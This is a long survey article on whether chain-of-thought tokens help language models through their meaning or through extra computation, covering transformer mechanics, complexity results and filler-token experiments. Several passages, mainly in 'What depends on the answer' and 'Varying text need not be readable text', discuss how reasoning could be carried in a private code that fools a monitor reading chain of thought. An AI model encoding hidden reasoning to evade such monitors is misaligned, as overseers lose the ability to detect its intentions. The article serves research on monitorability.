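# Whether reasoning tokens help through their content or through added computation

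## Why writing text before answering might help

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. It can answer a question directly, or it can write out some working before its final answer. Researchers call this working a chain of thought, or reasoning text. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got models to produce it by putting a few demonstrations in the prompt, meaning solved examples with every step spelled out. The model then wrote its own steps for the next question. Models often answer better this way, especially when a problem has several steps. Developers have since trained reasoning models, usually by rewarding correct final answers, to write long reasoning text without any demonstrations.

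It is harder to say why the text helps. It may hold intermediate results for the model, as paper does for a person doing long multiplication. The added computation may also help, since a language model performs a fixed round of computation for every token, so even a row of dots would give it more computation before it answers.

### How a transformer produces text

At each step, the model takes in all the tokens so far and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software running the model picks one, usually at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the phrase "so long and thanks for". The model gives "all" a high probability, the software adds it, and the next run starts from the longer phrase. The reasoning text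 and the final answer are both generated this way.

Almost all leading models are transformers, networks of stacked layers. A stack may have 12 to 96 layers or more (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, transformer chapter in an earlier draft of their book). Each token in the text has its own column running up through the stack. The column starts as a vector (a list of numbers) that represents the token and its position, and each layer adds to it. A forward pass is one run through all the layers, ending in a prediction for the next token.

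Columns exchange information only through a mechanism called attention. At every layer the model computes three further vectors for each position: a query, a key and a value. To update position *i*, it compares that position's query *q* with the key *k* of position *i* itself and of every earlier position *j*, and converts the scores into weights that add up to one:

weight(*i*, *j*) = softmax of (*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ) / √*d*

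Here *d* is the length of the key vectors, and softmax is the function that turns a list of scores into positive weights that sum to one. Position *i* then receives the values of all those positions, each multiplied by its weight, and nothing from later positions.

New text at the end never changes the columns before it, so the software stores their keys and values instead of computing them again. This saves time, but Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) point out in *State over Tokens* that the model could rebuild all the stored keys and values from the tokens alone.

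Information can therefore move only up through the layers and from earlier positions to later ones. What layer 40 computes at one position can feed layer 41 at a later position, but it can reach layer 10 only through the token that the software picks and appends. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) make this point central to their case for reading what models write. The token is a narrow channel, since one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most about 17 bits.

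Some newer designs loosen the restriction. Looped transformers repeat part of the forward pass several times between tokens, so they can perform more steps in sequence without writing anything. DeltaNet-type models, such as Kimi K3, also pass some information forward in a hidden state, though *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) rates the extra depth as moderate.

### Four explanations

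In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) asked models, "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?" The model has to recall two numbers, 74 and 6, and add them to get 80. The two recalls are parallel computation, which can happen at many positions at once because neither part depends on the other. The addition is serial computation because it needs both results first. To answer directly, the model has to do all of this in one pass through its layers.

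One way text before the answer can help is by giving the model more room to compute. Ten dots between the question and the answer add ten columns, where a column is the stack of layers above one token. The layers above one dot might recall 74 while those above another recall 6, and the answer position could then collect both through attention and add them. The dots are filler tokens, meaning tokens with no bearing on the question, and the filler gain is the rise in accuracy when an experimenter adds them to a direct answer. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) stress in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* that, on this account, the choice of token hardly matters as long as its column has spare capacity. Complexity theory describes formal limits on what the added columns can compute.

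Text can also serve as a record. Once the model has written "74", the first layer receives that number on the next forward pass, and every layer is available for the next step. Levy and colleagues compare this to solving a problem on a whiteboard when your memory resets every ten seconds. You read the board, think, add one word, and forget everything else. The tungsten sum is short enough that a capable model might manage without writing anything down. But suppose the question went on to ask for the element whose number is that sum (mercury), then for the number of letters in its name (seven), then for the element with that number (nitrogen). Each lookup needs the result of the one before, and a long enough chain requires more steps than any fixed number of layers can perform. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*,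 picture the whole run as many copies of one network, connected by the tokens that pass between them. A single copy can do a lot of work in parallel but only a limited amount in series, and the written tokens allow more steps in series.

The everyday explanation is that the text helps through its reader's meaning, which is what it says when read as ordinary language or as notation with known rules. "Tungsten has atomic number 74" is true and relevant, and "74 + 6 =" is nearly always followed by 80 in the human writing from which the model learned. This is a stronger claim than saying the text works as a record. A record only has to contain carried information, meaning whatever a later step takes from earlier tokens, and that need not match what a reader sees. Levy and colleagues imagine a program that adds ten to every intermediate number it writes and subtracts ten when it reads the number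 back. A model that did this while adding the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon would write 84 and 16, then answer 80. Both written values would be false, but the model could still use them to get the right answer. Korbak and colleagues think that current models mostly use words much as people do, because they learned from so much human text. That is a reasonable default, but it depends on training, and nothing in the architecture guarantees it.

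Finally, the text may be a cue. Each prediction depends on everything written so far, so text in the style of a careful worked solution can shift the model towards careful answers, or simply the right format, even if no particular fact in it helps. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) raise this possibility in a footnote to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, describing the model as imitating "a more cautious or thoughtful agent". A fixed run of counting numbers carries no information about tungsten, but Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, allow that even this filler may act as a cue to procedure.

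### Why "content or computation" is a poor choice of question

Discussions often reduce these explanations to two, which Wang and Reid (2026) name most clearly in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* The semantic-trace hypothesis holds that the text helps by stating facts, operations and intermediate values that the model can use. The forward-pass-computation hypothesis holds that the text helps mainly because more tokens allow more computation before the model answers.

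The written "74" provides content, since it correctly states tungsten's atomic number, and it also lets the next forward pass use its layers for the sum because the lookup is already done. Deleting it removes both the fact and the saved computation, so measuring the resulting drop in performance cannot show how much each contributed.

Part of the confusion is that "computation" can mean parallel or serial computation. Extra positions allow more parallel computation, and almost any token will do for that. Serial computation beyond the depth of one pass needs tokens that depend on what the model has just computed. A dot is the same whether the layers under it arrived at 74 or at nothing, so a thousand dots add no such serial steps. Pfau and colleagues call computation "instance-adaptive" when a later token depends on what an earlier one found, and they note that filler cannot support it.

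If writing dots before answering doesn't improve a model's performance on a task, that counts against extra positions as the explanation for why reasoning text helps. The task may still need extra serial computation, which dots don't provide. Conversely, a model that gains from dots may still depend on the content of its reasoning when it writes in words.

### Testing the explanations by changing the text

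To separate the explanations, researchers change the text between the question and the answer and see whether the answer changes. The table shows the main changes applied to the tungsten question. In each case, the experimenter supplies the text and then a prompt such as "Answer:", so the model cannot add its own reasoning.

| Text before the answer | What it keeps | What it removes | What a gain or loss would suggest |
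|---|---|---|---|
| None (direct answer) | The question | Extra positions, record, relevant statements, cue | This is the baseline for the other rows |
| Correct reasoning: "Tungsten has atomic number 74. Carbon has atomic number 6. 74 + 6 = 80." | Everything | Nothing | A gain shows that the text helps, without showing why |
| Dots: ". . . . . . . ." | Extra positions | Facts, intermediate results, the style of a worked solution | Gain: the positions are useful, or the dots act as a cue. No gain: positions alone do not explain the benefit on this task |
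| Wrong step: "Tungsten has atomic number 73. Carbon has atomic number 6." | Style, the fact about carbon | The correct value for tungsten, the written sum | A loss, with the answer 79: the model used the written number. No loss, with the answer 80: it ignored or corrected the number |
| Scrambled words: "6 number = Tungsten 80 has atomic 74 + Carbon number 6 has 74 atomic" | The same words and numbers | Order, grammar, which number goes with which element | Loss compared with correct reasoning: the order carries something. No loss: the words alone may be enough |
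| Swapped reasoning: "Iron has atomic number 26. Oxygen has atomic number 8. 26 + 8 = 34." | Form, style, the plan of two lookups and a sum | Facts about tungsten and carbon | Gain over the direct answer: positions, cue or plan help without the facts. Loss, with the answer 34: the model copied the text |

The third column matters most because almost no change removes only one thing. Swapped reasoning has the wrong facts but still shows the model how to approach the problem, which is a kind of content. The scrambled version still contains "80", so a model could score well by copying it. The wrong-step text stops before the sum because, if it ended in "= 79", an answer of 79 might show only that the model repeated the last number. Wang and Reid deal with copying by replacing every number in the reasoning with a placeholder, so the model has to compute the answer again.

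In 2022, Wei and colleagues tested three explanations for why chain-of-thought prompts help, each with its own control. To test whether more computation was enough, they had the model write only dots before answering, one for each character in the equation needed to solve the problem. To test whether the equation was the useful part, they had the model write only the equation before answering. In the third control, the reasoning came after the answer. This should work about as well as the usual order if chain-of-thought prompts help only by making relevant knowledge easier for the model to access, but it should not help if the model uses the steps to reach its answer.

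Lanham and colleagues added two tests suited to reasoning that a model has written itself. In the first, they cut the text off after each sentence and asked for the answer, to see whether the later sentences could still change it. In the second, they had a language model reword the text. Rewording keeps the meaning a reader would see but disrupts any hidden information encoded in the exact phrasing, so a large drop in accuracy would suggest that the benefit came from the phrasing.

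Even results that look clear need careful interpretation. Dots and scrambled sentences are unlike most of a model's training data, so accuracy may fall just because the input is unfamiliar. Added tokens also change the answer's position and how attention is spread over the prompt, so Baherwani and colleagues do not attribute gains from filler tokens to extra computation alone. When an experimenter supplies correct reasoning, part of the problem is already solved, so success shows that the model can use such text, but not that it would have written it or needed to.

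### What depends on the answer

Reasoning text seems to show what a model is about to do, so Korbak and colleagues want to use automated monitors to read it and flag signs of intended misbehaviour. How far to trust such a monitor depends on why the model writes the text. For some tasks, a model may need to write its reasoning down because the chain of steps is too long for one forward pass. Some of the reasoning then has to pass through the text, where a monitor has a chance of catching signs of misbehaviour. For easier tasks, the model may only tend to write its reasoning down, and further training can weaken that tendency. If the text helps mainly because the extra positions allow more computation, the words could be unrelated to the model's reasoning.

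Text that comes before an answer doesn't necessarily influence it, as Lanham and colleagues observe. A model's answer of 80 can already be determined before the model writes anything about tungsten. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) likewise treats reasoning text as something that later computation can use or ignore, and uses changes to the text to find out which. Even if the answer followed every such change, that would show only that the text guides the model. The text could do so through a code like the one that adds ten, which would mislead a monitor that took the words at face value. Whether the text affects the answer, and whether it does so through its ordinary meaning, also bear on whether "deliberation" is the right word, a question that philosophers have approached in several ways.

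## What extra tokens can compute in theory

Filler tokens such as dots let a transformer do more computation in parallel, while written reasoning tokens can also add serial steps. Most of the theory about extra tokens starts from that difference.

### The longest chain of dependent steps

Within one forward pass, information moves only up through the layers, so a transformer with *L* layers can perform at most *L* dependent layer operations in sequence.

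Suppose an experimenter puts *T* dots between the question and the answer. Because all the dots are known in advance, the model can process them in parallel. The dots add many paths through the network, but every path still passes through the same *L* layers, so the longest chain of dependent layer operations is *L* regardless of *T*.

If the model writes the *T* tokens itself, the first one comes out of a full pass through *L* layers. The software feeds that token in at the bottom, and the next pass can add another *L* operations to the chain. Writing *T* tokens takes *T* passes, and the answer takes one more:

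- Fixed filler: longest chain = *L*
- Written tokens: longest chain = (*T* + 1) × *L*

A model with 94 layers and 100 extra tokens can perform 94 sequential operations if the tokens are dots and 101 × 94 = 9,494 if they are written text.

Both figures are upper bounds on the length of a path. They don't show that any model performs 9,494 useful steps in a row, and most questions wouldn't need them. The longer path exists only if the written tokens can vary. If a model always writes dots, the dots carry no results from one pass to the next, so the bound drops back to 94 even though the model still runs a pass for each dot.

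A layer is a coarse unit, since attention alone involves multiplying, exponentiating and summing over many positions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a finer unit to measure "opaque serial depth", the length of the longest computation a model can do without interpretable intermediate steps such as written reasoning. Using this kind of count, *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts the upper bound for Gemma 4 26B A4B, a Google language model, at 21,235 for a context of 256,000 tokens. Dots add a little depth by this measure, because sums over more positions take longer. But *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* gives the growth for standard models as logarithmic, so doubling the context adds only a roughly constant amount.

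The forum post *Filler tokens don't allow sequential reasoning* compares filler to making a model's layers bigger, and written reasoning to adding layers. It also notes that bigger layers can sometimes substitute for extra ones. To answer "If carbon's atomic number is even, name the capital of France, otherwise the capital of Spain," a person would check the number first and then recall one capital. A model with spare capacity can recall both capitals while it checks the number, then discard one. So a task that people do step by step may not require sequential steps, and working out which tasks do takes some complexity theory.

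### Circuits that get wider but never deeper

Theorists model a transformer as a Boolean circuit, a network of simple gates that turns input bits into an output bit. The size of a circuit is how many gates it has. Its depth is how many gates a signal passes through on the longest route from input to output.

TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits can solve at a fixed depth, however long the input gets. Each input length *n* has its own circuit, and the number of gates can grow only polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*². The gates are AND, OR, NOT and majority, which outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. Each gate except NOT can take any number of inputs.

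Majority gates let a circuit count. Parity, for example, is the problem of deciding whether a string of bits has an odd number of 1s. One row of gates can test in parallel whether the string has at least one 1, at least two, at least three and so on. A string with three 1s passes tests one, two and three. Two of those tests are odd-numbered and one is even-numbered, and the surplus of one shows that the count is odd. Without majority gates, the same limits on depth and size define a smaller class, AC⁰, which does not include parity.

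A transformer that answers directly fits this description because it has a fixed number of layers, and majority circuits of fixed depth can do each layer's arithmetic on short numbers. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) build on their earlier proof that such a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰. The proof assumes "log precision", meaning that the numbers inside the model have a number of bits proportional to log *n*.

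Pfau and colleagues explain why adding dots doesn't break the limit. Suppose the question has *n* tokens and the experimenter adds *n*² dots. If simulating the model on an input of length *m* takes about *m*³ gates, simulating it on the padded input takes about *n*⁶. That number is much larger but still polynomial, and the depth hasn't changed. The same is true for any polynomial amount of filler.

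### Checking triples: a job for filler

Pfau and colleagues chose 3SUM as a problem inside TC⁰ where filler should help, and also trained small models on it. The task is to determine whether any three items in a list add up to zero. Each item is a short row of digits, and the sums keep only the last digit in each place. Twelve items make 220 triples. No check depends on any other, so a wide enough network can check all 220 at once and then combine the results to determine whether any triple sums to zero.

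In logic, 3SUM is written as "there is an *x*, there is a *y* and there is a *z* such that *x* + *y* + *z* = 0". Phrases like "there is" and "for every" are quantifiers, and quantifier depth is how many are nested inside one another. "Some item is zero" has depth one, "every item has another that cancels it" has depth two, and 3SUM has depth three. Each added quantifier multiplies the number of combinations to check by *n*, but the checks can run in parallel.

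Attention compares positions in pairs, so a single layer has difficulty relating three items at once. Filler tokens add positions where the model can represent the extra combinations. Pfau and colleagues argue that *n*ᵏ filler tokens are enough for a problem with *k* nested quantifiers, each ranging over *n* values, because this allows one token for each combination of values.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) turn this idea into a proof in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*. For twelve items and three variables, their general method would use 12³ = 1,728 blank tokens, one for each choice of *x*, *y* and *z*. The column above each token first tests its triple. To check whether a suitable *z* exists, it then attends to the twelve columns that share its *x* and *y* and checks whether any passed. It does the same for *y* and then for *x*. Each level of the formula takes one layer,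 so a longer list needs more tokens but no more layers.

Every problem in TC⁰ has a fixed formula of this kind if the language also includes a quantifier for "most pairs of positions". Transformers with polynomial padding can therefore solve exactly the problems in TC⁰. The proof uses an idealised form of attention, in which each head splits all its weight equally among the highest-scoring positions.

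*Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) reaches the same class with a different construction. Developers add pause tokens to a model's vocabulary and train the model to use them as extra positions, though this proof works with any blank symbol. Some of the tokens act as gates in a circuit and others as the wires between them. One transformer layer copies values onto the wires and the next computes the gates, so two transformer layers simulate one circuit layer.

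### Composing permutations: a job for written steps

Suppose there are five cups on a table and a list of instructions, each of which rearranges all five. The task is to give the final order. A person with paper can do this easily by writing down the current arrangement, one of 120 possible, after each instruction. A model can do the same with one token per instruction.

Tracking the cups without writing is harder, because what instruction 50 does to a particular cup depends on where instruction 49 left it. A solver can partly shorten the work by merging neighbouring pairs of instructions into single rearrangements, then merging the results, and so on. A list of 1,024 instructions takes ten rounds of merging, and each doubling of the list adds one more. A circuit of fixed depth can complete only a fixed number of rounds, so it can't process lists beyond a certain length this way.

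Problems that this kind of merging can solve belong to the class NC¹, whose circuits have two-input gates and a depth that grows with log *n*. David Barrington proved in 1986 that composing permutations of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹. If fixed-depth majority circuits could compose them, TC⁰ and NC¹ would be the same class. Most complexity theorists think the classes differ, but no one has proved it.

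Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) show in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that, if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no transformer of fixed depth can compose such lists directly at every length, but one that writes *n* intermediate tokens can. A transformer given polynomially many filler tokens, such as dots, stays inside TC⁰, so under the same assumption it can't compose them at every length either.

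The same limit applies to more familiar tasks. In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied arithmetic expressions with brackets and systems of linear equations, using whole numbers modulo a prime to avoid rounding. Again assuming that the two classes differ, they proved that a log-precision transformer of fixed depth and polynomial width must fail at some problem size if it answers directly. A transformer of constant size can solve both tasks if it writes out its working. Five layers are enough to do the arithmetic one operation at a time, and four are enough to solve the equations by eliminating one variable at a time.

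### How much text it takes

Li and colleagues prove a more general result, that *T* written tokens let a transformer simulate any circuit with *T* gates. At each step, information attached to the position identifies the next gate and its two inputs. The model attends to the two earlier values, computes the gate and writes the result as a 0 or a 1. The first layer can then use that value, however deep in the circuit its gate was. Li and colleagues cite this reuse of written values to explain why the dots-only control of Wei and colleagues did no better than direct answers. Another possible explanation is that the model failed to use dots that could have helped it.

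In Merrill and Sabharwal's 2023 proof, a transformer simulates a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, with one machine step per written token. The table summarizes these results for a transformer of fixed depth.

| Tokens before the answer, for an input of length *n* | What the transformer can solve | Conditions and open points |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ | Log precision |
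| Polynomially many filler tokens | Exactly TC⁰ | Idealised attention. London and Kanade could not prove that this exceeds the row above at log precision |
| About log *n* written tokens | Still only problems in TC⁰, according to Li and colleagues | Fixed-point numbers. Merrill and Sabharwal prove a looser limit and know of no concrete problem where so few tokens help |
| About *n* written tokens | Everything a finite-state machine can decide, including permutation composition | Exceeds filler only if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ |
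| Polynomially many written tokens | Exactly P, the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time | Idealised attention and slightly modified layers. Exceeds filler only if TC⁰ and P differ |

The middle row may look odd, since even a few written tokens lengthen the path. Li and colleagues explain it by enumeration. Ten binary tokens can form only 1,024 texts, so a wide circuit can work through all of them at once and keep the one the model would have written. This is the two-capitals trick on a larger scale. The formula (*T* + 1) × *L* therefore overstates what a short text adds. With 100 binary tokens there are about 10³⁰ possible texts, too many for a circuit to enumerate feasibly.

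### What the theorems leave open

Much of the case for written reasoning over filler depends on separations between complexity classes that no one has proved. London and Kanade do prove one result, that filler can't always replace layers in transformers that use a constant number of bits per number. For any given depth, some deeper transformer can solve problems that transformers of that depth can't, even with polynomially many pause tokens.

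The gain from filler is also easier to prove at constant precision. London and Kanade show that polynomially many pause tokens let such a transformer compute all of AC⁰ instead of only part of it, provided that the weights may differ for each input length. If one procedure has to generate the weights for every length, their proof covers only models of a given depth and needs more than polynomially many tokens. Filler substitutes for width, so how much it helps also depends on how wide the model already is. London and Kanade let the model's vectors grow only with log *n*. When Li and colleagues let the vectors grow polynomially, a transformer that answers directly can already compute all of TC⁰ at log precision, which leaves nothing for filler to add.

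Many of the older proofs also round only at the end of a sum, while real models typically use 16-bit or 32-bit floating-point numbers and round after each addition. Li and colleagues show that the TC⁰ limit survives step-by-step rounding for fixed-point numbers, but they leave the question open for log-precision floating-point numbers. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in their survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, warn that small choices about attention or precision can change what a model can express. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) calls the results for unpadded transformers brittle, but finds that those for padded transformers hold across types of attention and model widths, as long as the model has enough memory per token to tell positions apart.

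These theorems all describe what happens as inputs grow without limit. Feng and colleagues prove that direct answers fail at some input length, but their theorem doesn't give that length. For the cups, it could be enormous. If each round of merging took three layers, a 94-layer model could do 31 rounds, enough to merge about two billion instructions. The theory therefore doesn't rule out such a model composing a thousand permutations in one pass.

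Training may not find that solution. Li and colleagues trained small transformers on permutation composition, and without written steps accuracy mostly stayed near 20%, the rate for guessing among five options. London and Kanade found a similar problem with parity, even though it is well inside TC⁰. They trained a two-layer transformer on strings of 20 to 300 bits. With only the final answer as a training signal, it did not beat chance at any length, even with pause tokens. The pauses helped once training also supplied the correct result of each "at least *j* ones" test.

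Most of the limits also concern worst cases. A model that answers directly can fail on only a few rare inputs, so a worst-case limit may hardly affect its average accuracy. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) instead defines a task's ceiling as the best average accuracy that any fixed-depth circuit of polynomial size can reach. For composing long lists drawn from the 60 even permutations of five objects, the paper gives a ceiling of essentially chance, or one in 60. At log precision, this result must depend on the unproved assumption that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, because proving that fixed-depth circuits fail on this task would also prove that the two classes differ.

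### Varying text need not be readable text

He and colleagues then prove that if an experimenter replaces a model's reasoning with something that doesn't depend on it, such as dots or the question repeated, accuracy can be no higher than the task's ceiling, however the model was trained. They checked this on small transformers that had learned to write the running result of a list of permutations. The models solved every length tested, from 8 to 128, but their accuracy fell to chance when the experimenters erased the running results.

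For work that is serial in this sense, the tokens have to carry information that varies with the problem. The proofs don't require the tokens to express it in any particular way, and He and colleagues state that the text doesn't need to be faithful or readable. Feng and colleagues' models write ordinary mathematical notation, which shows that readable working is enough. Li and colleagues' simulated circuits also work, though they write strings of 0s and 1s that no one could interpret without the wiring diagram.

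A private code would also work for tracking the cups. If a model numbered the 120 arrangements in an arbitrary order and wrote "17, 84, 3", the next pass could work out exactly where the cups are from each number, but a reader who didn't know the numbering could not.

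## Replacing reasoning with filler in models not trained for it

In theory, dots before an answer let a transformer do more computation in parallel. A model trained only on ordinary text may never have learned to use this extra computation, and tests in 2022 and 2023 mostly found that dots made no difference. Since 2025, researchers have measured clear gains in several newer models. The cause of these gains is less certain, because adding filler changes other things besides the amount of computation.

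### The first tests found almost no gain

Wei and colleagues ran their three controls on two Google models, LaMDA (137 billion parameters) and PaLM (540 billion). The main test was GSM8K, which consists of school maths word problems, and written reasoning more than doubled PaLM's accuracy on it. Both models scored about the same with dots in place of the reasoning as they did when answering directly. They also did no better when they wrote the reasoning after the answer, which suggests that the steps do more than help the models access relevant knowledge.

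Writing only the equation did little on GSM8K either, but it helped on easier problems with one or two steps. For example, if Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three, the equation follows directly from the question. Wei and colleagues conclude that GSM8K questions are too hard for the model to translate into an equation without first writing out steps in words.

The dots control was a weaker test of extra computation than it looks. An equation like "5 + 6 = 11" gives only ten dots, while the written solution to Roger's problem takes about twenty words and symbols. Tokenizers, which split text into tokens, often combine several dots into one, so the model may have gained only a few extra positions.

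Lanham and colleagues replaced a 175-billion-parameter assistant model's reasoning with repeated ellipses on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they tried filler lengths from zero up to the length of the longest of 100 reasoning samples, in steps of five tokens. Accuracy didn't rise on any benchmark. On some it fell slightly at longer lengths, perhaps because the input was unfamiliar.

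This result is weaker evidence where written reasoning helped little, because filler then had little benefit to reproduce. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, written reasoning raised accuracy from 28% to 43%, and ellipses recovered none of that gain. On the other seven benchmarks, written reasoning changed accuracy by between −4.7 and +4.4 points. The prompt also included no examples of filler followed by an answer, and such examples turned out to matter for some later models.

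GPT-4 was a partial exception. In informal tests on four kinds of maths problem in 2023, it wrote filler such as the alphabet or a run of numbers before answering. Its accuracy on GSM8K rose by about ten percentage points, and a slightly different prompt produced a similar rise. It didn't improve at continuing number sequences, and its results for addition and greatest common divisors were too noisy to show a trend. GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 didn't improve and often got the filler wrong, for instance by skipping a number while counting to 20.

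Parallel computation does not easily explain that pattern. The clear gain came on word problems, which usually need one step after another, rather than on greatest common divisors, which a wide enough network can find by testing many candidates at once. Another possible explanation is that the odd-looking input pushed GPT-4 away from habits picked up in chat training that hurt its maths.

### Small open models

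Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025), in *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, tested models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, again without demonstrations. They inserted between 16 and 8,192 copies of one token, such as a space, a line break or a full stop, just before the word "Answer:". Lanham and colleagues had also used two of the benchmarks, MMLU (exam questions from 57 subjects) and the harder part of ARC (school science questions). Jang and colleagues scored each question by comparing the probabilities the model gave to the option letters, so a model couldn't lose marks by answering in the wrong format.

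The table gives accuracy in percent for direct answers and for answers after 64 spaces.

| Model | MMLU, direct | MMLU, 64 spaces | ARC, direct | ARC, 64 spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 40.6 | 43.9 | 42.7 | 53.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 60.0 | 57.0 | 74.9 | 73.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.0 | 67.0 | 78.6 | 80.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 78.7 | 78.2 | 92.2 | 92.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 82.5 | 82.7 | 95.2 | 95.1 |

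SmolLM2, the smallest model, gained the most, up to 12.4 points with its best filler. Jang and colleagues take this as a sign that filler makes up for limited capacity, which would fit the theoretical result that filler substitutes for width. But Gemma lost accuracy on both benchmarks, while Llama, twice its size, gained on both. The two Qwen models already answered more than 90% of ARC questions correctly, so they had little room to improve there. The 12.4-point gain is also the best result from many combinations of token and length, so it probably overstates the gain on new questions. And because SmolLM2 chooses among a few letters and is often wrong, filler could help it just by weakening a bias towards one of them.

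The choice of filler token made a large difference. Padding tokens, which developers use to fill out short inputs, greatly reduced most models' performance once there were more than 64 of them. Llama did best with them, but it has no dedicated padding token, so its end-of-text marker served as the filler. Very long filler reduced almost every model's performance. With 8,192 spaces, Llama's accuracy on MMLU fell to 26%, about the rate for guessing among four options.

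Jang and colleagues also tested saved copies of one model, OLMo-2 13B, from different points in its training. Adding 64 line breaks lowered its accuracy on ARC throughout the first stage of pretraining, which made up more than 90% of the total. The filler stopped hurting and began to help slightly only in the second half of the last stage. During later training on instructions, the model scored about one point higher with filler. If other models develop the same way, some early models may have had too little training to benefit, though a one-point gain in one model is weak evidence for that.

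### Gains on short calculations

The largest gains come from questions that take a few short steps, which the model must work out without writing them down. Brauer and colleagues gave DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, two large open models, five demonstrations that each contained filler. Each model then saw a new question, the same kind of filler and the word "Answer:". The table gives accuracy for direct answers, then the best reported accuracy with filler.

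| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | Mozart's age at death plus 93 | 54% → 72% | not reported |
| Sum of two facts | Atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Letter in a name | Last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| System of equations | See below | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% (easier version) |

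In a system of equations where *bec* = 50 and *cad* = 2 × *bec* − 21, the model might have to find 2 × *cad* − 29. This means getting from 50 to 100, 79, 158 and finally 129, while ignoring variables that the question doesn't need. Dots helped most on this task, even though each step depends on the one before. Four short operations can fit into one pass through DeepSeek V3's roughly 60 layers, and the extra positions could still help with other parts of the problem, such as finding the right variables among the irrelevant ones.

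On the sum of two facts, using counting numbers as filler changed 135 of DeepSeek V3's 1,500 answers (9%) from wrong to right. Overall accuracy rose by only about three points, so the filler must also have changed some answers from right to wrong.

Dots, counting numbers and the alphabet worked about equally well as filler on the one-fact task. When Brauer and colleagues scrambled the order of the numbers or letters, accuracy levelled off about ten points lower, though still above the level for direct answers. A scrambled alphabet provides as many positions as an ordered one, so the number of positions can't be the whole explanation. Longer filler helped more up to a point, after which the gain levelled off and then shrank. A third large model, Qwen 3 480B, gained four points on the letter task and none on addition.

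Filler also helped Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, when Brauer and colleagues suppressed its written reasoning. Its accuracy rose from 39% to 48% on sums of two facts and from 31% to 46% on equations. They also asked it to write the filler itself. It followed the format in 927 of 1,300 attempts at the equation task, and in most of the others it answered immediately. Among the 927, accuracy was 28.7% without filler, 39.2% with 25 dots and 45.8% with 25 counting numbers. Excluding the attempts that broke the format could favour easier problems, but the gain is close to the one from filler supplied by the experimenters.

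Brauer and colleagues credit Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, with overturning the view that off-the-shelf models can't use filler. They describe posts from 2025 and 2026 in which he found that recent versions of Gemini and Claude answered questions with several lookups more accurately when given filler, without being trained to use it. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on questions with three lookups rose from 18% to 34% with 300 counting tokens.

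### Thirteen models with the same filler

Baherwani and colleagues compared 13 models on two tasks with 1,000 problems each. The tasks were multiplying two four-digit numbers and solving arithmetic problems with five to seven nested operations, in the style of ((1 + 3) − (15 mod 7)) × 2. Every prompt contained ten demonstrations. In the filler condition, the numbers from 1 to 100 (about 200 tokens) came before each answer, both in the demonstrations and after the new question. The table gives accuracy in percent for seven of the models, first for direct answers and then with filler.

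| Model | Nested arithmetic | Four-digit multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 → 57.0 | 71.8 → 81.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 → 61.7 | 96.0 → 97.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5 → 40.2 | 61.0 → 65.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 → 32.7 | 70.6 → 77.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6 → 14.1 | 77.0 → 82.7 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9 → 13.4 | 42.2 → 39.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 → 9.7 | 69.6 → 69.2 |

On nested arithmetic, the models that could already solve a fair share of the problems gained most from filler, and those that solved fewer than 15% gained almost nothing. Jang and colleagues found nearly the reverse, with the weakest model gaining most. Both patterns could hold if filler helps with problems a model can almost solve, since the multiple-choice questions were easier and even SmolLM2 could answer some of them. DeepSeek V3.2 fits this explanation less well, because it solved a third of the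 arithmetic problems directly and still didn't gain.

Qwen3-235B gained nothing from counting numbers as filler on either task. But on a third task, which was to count the variables in a short piece of code, its accuracy rose with all 17 kinds of filler that Baherwani and colleagues tried.

Claude Opus 4.6's improvement on nested arithmetic, from 61.7% to 91.7%, is the most striking result in the comparison but also the least reliable. With most models, the experimenters could start the model's reply with the filler and the word "Answer:", so the model only had to add the number. The interface for Opus 4.6 doesn't allow this, so the model had to write the filler itself, and in about 90% of its replies it also worked through the problem in words. Baherwani and colleagues discarded those replies. The rest probably came mostly from easier problems, which the model was more likely to answer without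 working through them in words.

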